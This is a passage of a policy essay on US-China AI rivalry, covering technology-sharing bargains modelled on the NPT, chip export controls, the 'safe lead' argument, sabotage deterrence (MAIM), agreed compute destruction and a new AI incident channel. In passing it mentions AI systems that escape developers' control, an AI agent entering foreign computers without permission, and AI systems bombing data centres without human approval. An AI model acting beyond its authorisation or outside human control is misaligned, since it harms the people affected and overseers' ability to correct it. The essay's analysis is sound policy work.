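Neither state can cheat unnoticed in the basic model. Stafford and Trager also analyze a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. It can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research, but it keeps receiving the leader's technology. In some cases cheating is so tempting that the leader expects it and never agrees to share. In others the agreement holds even without monitoring the laggard, because the breakthrough is so far off, or accidents so likely or damaging, that secret research isn't worthwhile.

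In a second version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the two agree on a schedule for sharing, such as one discovery every three periods. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, it will find nothing in about 22% of those three-period stretches. It may then have nothing to share, and the laggard couldn't tell this from cheating. A pact can still hold for a time, but it could always collapse by accident.

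In each version, only one side's actions are hidden. Two great powers would both have secrets, and the paper doesn't show that a pact could last under those conditions.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the closest real example of sharing technology in exchange for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, members promise to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

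The superpowers hadn't planned to offer technology. By the end of 1966 they had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but many other countries, including some of their allies, objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final text guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. US intelligence estimated in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had reason to make concessions. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb that civilian help seemed a good trade for forgoing one. India and Israel were two of the closest to a bomb and stayed out, which also fits the effect.

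The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a technology bargain. He argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping countries that signed, and that it kept helping some that hadn't. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning other countries' consent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, which tied help more closely to membership.

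Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire weapons, is only part of the reason. Japan and West Germany had American protection, and Ukraine gave up the weapons on its soil partly in exchange for security assurances, which Russia later broke. The treaty is also poor evidence about rivals of similar strength, because it restrained weaker states while the superpowers went on adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s. A similar bargain over AI would require one great power to concede the lead to another.

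### States that stayed out or left

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003. In 1994 it had accepted a bargain much like the one in the model, agreeing to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The model includes both problems, a leader that shares too slowly and a laggard that works in secret. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

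Iran may be the next country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, which chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the government to consider leaving, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) reported. The request followed American and Israeli strikes that killed the previous supreme leader in February. Iran is still a member and officially denies wanting a bomb.

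Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, blames Iran's strategy for much of this. He complained that Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb while asking the world to believe it would never build one (The Economist, *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*). A country can come close to a weapon without openly leaving the treaty, and its rivals may decide to attack before it goes further. The model leaves out the option to attack, and fear of an attack could make a laggard less willing to stop short of a bomb.

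The dispute over Iran also damaged the treaty. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the main cause but suggests something else might have prevented agreement anyway.

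### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann argues in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that this was part of a wider pattern. He finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek and eventually get nuclear weapons, even if the help is only training scientists or supplying a research reactor. According to Stafford and Trager, the same study finds that joining the NPT makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

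The main reply, Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), covers only reactors built to generate electricity. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started a weapons programme in 0.17% of years, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the comparison, with 0.51% for countries that had a reactor and 0.20% for the rest. After controlling for differences such as wealth and the threats each country faced, Miller finds no clear link in either direction in nine versions of the analysis.

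These rates depend on very few cases. Miller's percentages imply 15 programme starts, four of them in countries with a power reactor working or under construction. Only one of those four countries had a working reactor. Miller acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect when events are so rare, but notes that most of his estimates are small and negative. His result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of power reactors, but not against a small one.

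The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Fuhrmann counts many kinds of nuclear cooperation, including agreements with countries that never built a power station, while Miller leaves out research reactors and training. Miller accepts that nuclear knowledge in general helps a country build weapons. Some of the effect Fuhrmann finds could also arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to seek civilian help.

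Miller gives two reasons why nuclear power programmes might restrain governments from seeking weapons. They attract foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, who are likely to notice a parallel weapons programme. They also make a country dependent on imported fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose from sanctions. Stafford and Trager describe a different mechanism in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard stays capable of racing and can therefore hold the leader to the deal.

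A lasting bargain may need to preserve China's ability to race while giving it a reason not to, and these aims call for different kinds of sharing. Shared AI research would preserve the ability, because a supplier can't take back what it has taught. A continuing supply of chips and access to data centres would give China a reason for restraint, because the supplier could stop providing them, much as it can stop delivering fuel.

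### Locks for a rival's weapons

A state can also share safety methods without asking for anything in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing the designs served American interests even if Moscow gave nothing back, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

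More complicated devices are harder to share. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but, according to later press reports, didn't give it the locks that prevent unauthorized use. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment would hide a switch that could disable their weapons. A rival may therefore refuse safety technology that it can't inspect or build for itself.

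The locks reduced the chance of an accidental war without making the weapons more destructive. They may still have had some military value, because a government that trusts the locks can station weapons in more places, which would be a form of risk compensation.

### What rivals could share in AI

Safety and usefulness are harder to separate in AI. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it better at following instructions and therefore a better product. Safety testing can also lead to more useful models, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's best performance when checking whether it can do something dangerous. One such technique, telling the model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and developers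 later built it into some of their systems.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of safety work by whether cooperating on each would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Could it raise capability? | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for checking claims about AI systems | Little, if they only confirm stated facts | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware; a partner may hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
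| Common rules and procedures | Little, since they record what both sides know | States may shape them to their own advantage |
| Shared software and computing power | Yes, because most tools have many uses | Tampering and misuse |
| Tests of AI systems | Yes, if they include ways to bring out top performance | Tests involving weapons or hacking may reveal secrets |

They consider the first two areas the easiest for rivals. For example, governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about it, or develop standards for protecting models from theft without revealing their own security arrangements. The two sides could guard against a hidden flaw in a checking method by publishing the code and rewarding anyone who finds a weakness.

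These are the closest equivalents to the early nuclear locks, but they would do little to keep a powerful system under control. Methods that might, such as ways to make AI reliably follow its developers' intentions, are also the most likely to make it more useful. Before sharing them, a government would have to decide whether making a rival's AI safer was worth making that rival somewhat stronger.

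In the two-state example from the start, whether a state benefits from sharing a safety method depends partly on whether its rival would deploy without it. If each state would lose 60 in a disaster, both deploy whatever happens. If one then gives the other a method that halves the risk of its deployment from 10% to 5%, the combined risk falls from 19% to 14.5%, which is worth 2.7 to the giver. A state is 22 worse off losing the contest than winning it, so the gift is worthwhile as long as it raises the rival's chance of winning by less than about 12 percentage points. But if each state would lose 130 in a disaster, both wait without the gift, and the same gift would lead the rival to deploy, since it would now expect to gain 10 and lose only 6.5.

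The United States has so far refused to share AI secrets with China, but Chinese companies have been learning from American models by training on their outputs (distillation). This weakens any bargain, because a country that is behind has little reason to offer restraint in exchange for knowledge it can copy. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, their technology will be a stronger inducement. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If that date were about seven months ago, the United States would be giving China research at roughly the level China has already reached, while asking it to stop developing its own frontier systems and trust that the United States would share more later.

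## Keeping a lead or threatening sabotage

A technology-sharing deal works only if the country that is behind trusts the leader to keep sharing. The United States could instead try to get far enough ahead that it can be cautious without losing its lead, or each power could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Neither strategy requires trust, but each side has to predict correctly how the other will react.

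### The case for a safe lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and make years of progress in months, just when developers would most need time for safety. He argued that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety and still arrive first, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare.

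In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that China would need millions of advanced chips to match the United States, and that export controls could leave America and its allies alone at the frontier, at least for a while. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes his view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. But a country that spends the months of its lead on safety can't also use them to make its advantage permanent.

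### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make such chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced much wider rules, with exemptions for some allies and for small orders. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, objected that the rules risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the wider rules.

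The older controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but let them rent those chips in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger site.

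The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs new permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report on them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, except for approved buyers.

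The rule requires a licence, so its effect depends largely on how many licences Washington grants. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently stay under it by renting smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve customers but awkward for a large training run. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will have little visible effect before mid-February 2027.

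It is hard to say whether the earlier controls slowed China, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them and China's chip industry was already behind when they began. China has far less computing power than the United States, which was the aim of the controls, but its best models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023. The controls may have achieved little because Chinese companies copied American models and found more efficient methods, or they may have kept China from catching up.

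Chinese companies also kept using American chips by renting, smuggling and buying them legally, so the controls have never had a full test. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a 2026 forum post that models attacks on computing power, starts from an estimate that China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes this share would fall to 9% if the United States partly closed those routes. A loss of about a third should show up in the performance of Chinese models within a year or two if chips matter as much as Amodei thinks.

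### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the laggard's enmity. The laggard's enmity matters because the leader cuts safety only to stop the laggard from overtaking it by skimping on safety. Chip controls therefore make the leader safer only if they increase its lead by a larger percentage than they increase the laggard's enmity. If they increased the lead from 0.45 to 0.6 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 90% to 67%. A more hostile laggard may also gamble on an unsafe system of its own, as the frustrated laggard does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

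The safe-lead argument also assumes that the race has an end. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, there is one prize, so a leader gains nothing by winning with time to spare and may as well use that time for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, being ahead brings more benefits every year, so a leader slows down only if its lead is small enough to be worth giving up. In their example with a 10% hazard, a leader more than about 18 months ahead keeps racing. If AI is that kind of contest, a leader with Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would keep racing instead of using the time for safety.

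Even a government that wanted to use its lead to work on safety would need a common rule to make its competing companies slow down. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests limiting leading companies to using 20% of their computing power for research and training. They now use perhaps half. He guesses, very tentatively, that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50%. If China kept its present pace, a seven-month lead would then last between 14 and 28 months.

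Kokotajlo expects the American lead to last longer, because Chinese companies copy so much that slowing American progress would slow them too. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated every American AI company. He offers no direct evidence, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise describes American AI research as vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. If this is right, the United States can protect a lead in chips much more easily than a lead in ideas.

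A lead does not prevent accidents by the laggard, which made up more than half of the danger in Gan's model of two countries when the leader kept to its best steady pace. To address this, Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once China could see that it would lose the race. But Stafford and Trager found that a leader too far ahead does better by keeping its discoveries to itself, so China would have reason to doubt an offer from a leader that far ahead.

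### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If American laboratories are as exposed as these accounts suggest, China may not need to catch up, because it could sabotage their work instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

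The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A state that starts one might gain weapons that could defeat a rival's nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the AI. Other states have reason to stop the recursion in either case. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, so governments may soon have to decide whether to stop a rival's recursion.

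A state's responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or disabling a data centre's cooling. Open cyberattacks would follow, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Each step is supposed to show growing alarm and give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which actions they would not tolerate, and to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. The original proposal would put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

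Sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI depends on a few fragile supply chains and on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury. But RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its programme whether it gave in or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on.

Simple arithmetic shows how much of this objection survives. Let G be what a state would gain from superintelligence, K the cost of trying, q the chance that a rival stops it and C any further harm the rival does. Trying is worthwhile if

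(1 − q)G > K + qC.

With G at 10 and K at 1, a rival that can only stop the project (C = 0) must succeed more than 90% of the time for its threat to deter. If C is 10, a success rate above 45% is enough, and if C is 30, above 22.5%. Sabotage alone therefore deters only if it is almost certain to work. Otherwise the rival has to threaten punishment beyond the AI programme, which could turn a dispute over data centres into a war.

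Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research and reveal what it was doing. This is a reasonable case for expecting delay, but a weaker claim than the theory's name implies.

### Red lines and false alarms

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "enough", yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and the government could decide afterwards whether it justified a nuclear response. Recursion would be harder to detect because it happens inside a company's computers. A developer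 could also keep a few people nominally in charge and claim that its research was not fully autonomous.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival's progress in AI is hard to see. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its makers had done so much with so little hardware. A rival watching the United States would have to track at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. Spying to check a laboratory's progress also looks the same as spying to steal its work, and a state that fears sabotage has strong reason to understate its progress.

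Mistakes could go in either direction. Arnold imagines American officials preparing to attack because they see China stockpiling chips, when the chips are meant for a national cloud service. China really is building such a cloud network, and Horinger is part of it.

A frightened government might attack on weak evidence. Suppose a rival's dominance would do it 100 units of harm, an attack would do it 20, including the expected retaliation, and the attack would certainly work. It should then attack once it thinks the rival's dominance is more than 20% likely. At exactly that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. Each side also has a reason to strike first, because it can work out that the other may be about to strike.

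Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say that the danger comes from the race rather than from MAIM. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence and consider attacking it even if nobody had written down a theory, and that talks about red lines would make them less likely to blunder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is fair, but it doesn't justify deliberately leaving data centres exposed, because that makes it easier for a state that has misread the evidence to attack.

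*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states could stop a rival's project only with missiles. Projects seem likely to become resistant, since each cyberattack shows the victim what to fix.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the arrangement is stable only if each side can both see and sabotage the other's work. The United States and China may each have only one of these abilities. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* considers a Chinese first strike on American computing power almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets with forces that have less reach.

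### How much time an attack would buy

That post's model estimates how long physical attacks on computing power would delay superintelligence. In the model, destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's AI chips causes surprisingly little delay, because so many new ones are on the way. If a country's stock was set to double in a year, the year's new chips would equal its original stock, so a country that lost 90% would be back to its old level in about 11 months.

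At their most effective, attacks on chip factories delay progress almost ten times as long, but only if they come early. Late in the race, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Governments are least likely to attack early, when the delay would be longest, because there is little evidence of danger yet. In every scenario modeled, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed progress by no more than three years.

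The victim can also give its remaining chips to one developer. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's computing power and uses 63% of that for research, or about 16% of the national total. An attack destroys four fifths of the total, and the government gives that company nine tenths of what survives, all for research. The company then has 18% of the original total for research, slightly more than before the attack. In the model, this kind of concentration nearly cancels the effect of a strike on both data centres and factories, and after a weaker strike it can leave the leading project better off.

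The model covers only attacks on computing power, and it assumes that the victim keeps building throughout the war no matter what. Killing researchers or wrecking the economy might delay AI for longer, but those are much larger acts of war. If the estimates are roughly right, an attacker would gain a few years and then face a more secretive, centralized and hostile rival.

The history of nuclear programmes supports the same conclusion. Allied saboteurs attacked the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's project, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel have attacked Iran's programme with computer code and then with bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran. But Iraq responded to the 1981 attack with a larger, secret programme, and Iran is now considering leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All the countries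 bombed were also weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. China is a closer comparison. The United States considered attacking its nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered doing so in 1969, but neither did.

### Destroying computers by agreement

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. The two countries would check each other's compliance with limits on AI research. They would also agree beforehand on how to destroy each other's computers, with this "mutually assured compute destruction" as the backstop if the deal broke down. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM.

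The plan needs a backstop because it lets both countries keep building data centres while they hold back research. According to Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, research that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same research would take less than a day.

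Kokotajlo describes two ways to get rid of the new computers. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new data centres in, say, Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without firing missiles at anyone's homeland. He would use both methods, in case one failed. This would remove some of the worst features of MAIM, because the attack would be quick, fairly bloodless and aimed at targets that both sides had accepted.

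Davidson doubts that any country would carry out a threat of sabotage. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return, but here the same expectation would discourage a country from punishing a rival that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own, which would do immediate and certain damage to China's economy. China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

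China would also come out of it weaker. Under the plan, it would have roughly half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Both countries would keep some older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and the United States has a ten-to-one advantage in those. A Chinese government that cared mainly about winning would therefore leave the American data centres alone and race. It would destroy them only if it was convinced that runaway research would probably end in disaster for everyone.

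Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and says it should be, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's computers over tariffs. He also concedes that a bluff could fail. Under a new president who strongly favoured AI, some American companies might say that progress on safety had shown them a safe path to superintelligence, and then begin runaway research. Other countries might be partly persuaded and not dare to destroy the data centres. He still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would first have gained several years of slower development.

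One of Davidson's remedies is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but the false alarms Arnold describes would then trigger attacks automatically. Davidson's other remedy is to ban new data centres and chip factories, so that there is less to destroy, and let research continue slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that spare computing power would help make up for the inefficiency of safer designs. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but would start without the extra data centres because building them later is easier than persuading a country to demolish them.

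## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Threats of sabotage are most dangerous when a government mistakes an accident for an attack, and the United States and China have made some progress on this risk. Since 2024 they have agreed that people should keep control of certain military decisions, started a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on what it builds.

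### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Chinese state radio, reported that they discussed risks and global rules and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise was easy to make because neither country was known to be planning to give up that control, and it included no means of verification. Little cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

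Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it as part of their trade talks. They held the first session in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Tying the dialogue to the trade talks gives it senior leaders, but also means a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

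At the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China each published an account of what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same two steps but called the technology AI.

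"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Researchers use the term for AI far more capable than people, but in the administration's usage an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary system. The White House said that both leaders agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

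The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that a person would have a part in every military decision made by SI, and that SI would not carry out "major military actions" on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it is vague. The first commitment covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation and let AI pick the targets.

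The understanding that humans should control military AI does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but the Chinese account named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

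The American and Chinese militaries also have reasons to let machines make more decisions. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can act faster than its opponents. The safety-performance trade-off applies here too, because waiting for human approval takes time, and an army that fears the other side will not wait has a reason to skip it.

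The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri, in a column for Caixin, still described it as upcoming. No public account of the session seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether it took place, let alone what it produced. (The Korea Times had taken the White House's November date to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, in which case Washington may consider the commitment met.)

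### What each side wants

Bessent had said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump has been less willing to cooperate. After the Washington summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China while the United States was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A few days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

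Instead, he offered the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on safety audits that the leaders of six major American technology companies signed. The accord avoids any concession to Beijing, but it does not bind Chinese developers, and a signatory that fell behind could abandon it. Its audits might still turn up incidents that the government would otherwise never hear about.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). These statements are hard to reconcile, but his government has acted more consistently, tightening the chip controls three days before the meeting.

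Xi has called more steadily for coordination. At the White House he said the two countries should ensure AI "is always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Beijing also wants the United Nations to play the central part in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These positions may be sincere, but a country that is behind would gain from rules that slowed the leader even if it didn't care about safety, so its support for such rules is weak evidence that it would hold back.

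### How an incident channel works

The governments have not said which incidents would require a notice or what a notice would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Specialists' comments to VOA before the November talks are the best available guide to these details.

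Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission, as OpenAI's agents had recently done elsewhere. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, while less serious cases could stay with technical staff.

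Triolo thinks each country would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to their own government, because a government can't warn its rival about incidents it doesn't know of. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Existing rules may be too slow, because an AI agent could spread through foreign networks well before a report is due. A California law that took effect in January 2026, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

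The rival also has to believe the notice. Suppose an American agent has entered the control systems of a Chinese power company, and Beijing initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. A warning from Washington before anyone in China notices is good evidence of an accident, because an attacker would rarely alert its target. If Washington would send such a warning after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, receiving one raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 89%. An explanation sent only after China has found the agent is much weaker evidence. Every government would admit to a real accident, but perhaps 90% of attackers would also claim the intrusion was accidental, so the chance of an accident rises only to 53%.

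The content of a warning matters for the same reason. A warning that includes the agent's access routes and how to shut it down would ruin an attack, so an attacker would be reluctant to send it. But those details might also reveal what the model can do and how its developer lost control of it. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

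### Earlier channels

Three Cold War arrangements dealt with similar problems.

| Arrangement | What prompts contact | Who contacts whom | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A leader decides that a crisis is serious enough | Washington and Moscow, by written message | Whatever the leader chooses |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | American and Soviet ships or aircraft operate close together | Crews signal each other; naval attachés report collisions | Manoeuvres, hazards and damage |
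| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radiation that could matter to safety in another country | The government where it happened, to affected countries and the IAEA | Time, place, cause and likely spread |

The Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the superpowers communicated. In October 1962 Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio because ordinary diplomatic messages took hours. The hotline opened the next year as a teleprinter link. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate. This episode is the best evidence for such a channel, because without the message Moscow could have mistaken the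 flights for the start of an American intervention. Soviet observers could also watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow didn't have to rely on Johnson's word.

A direct line does not by itself make a message credible. When President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly dismissed as false. A rival can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

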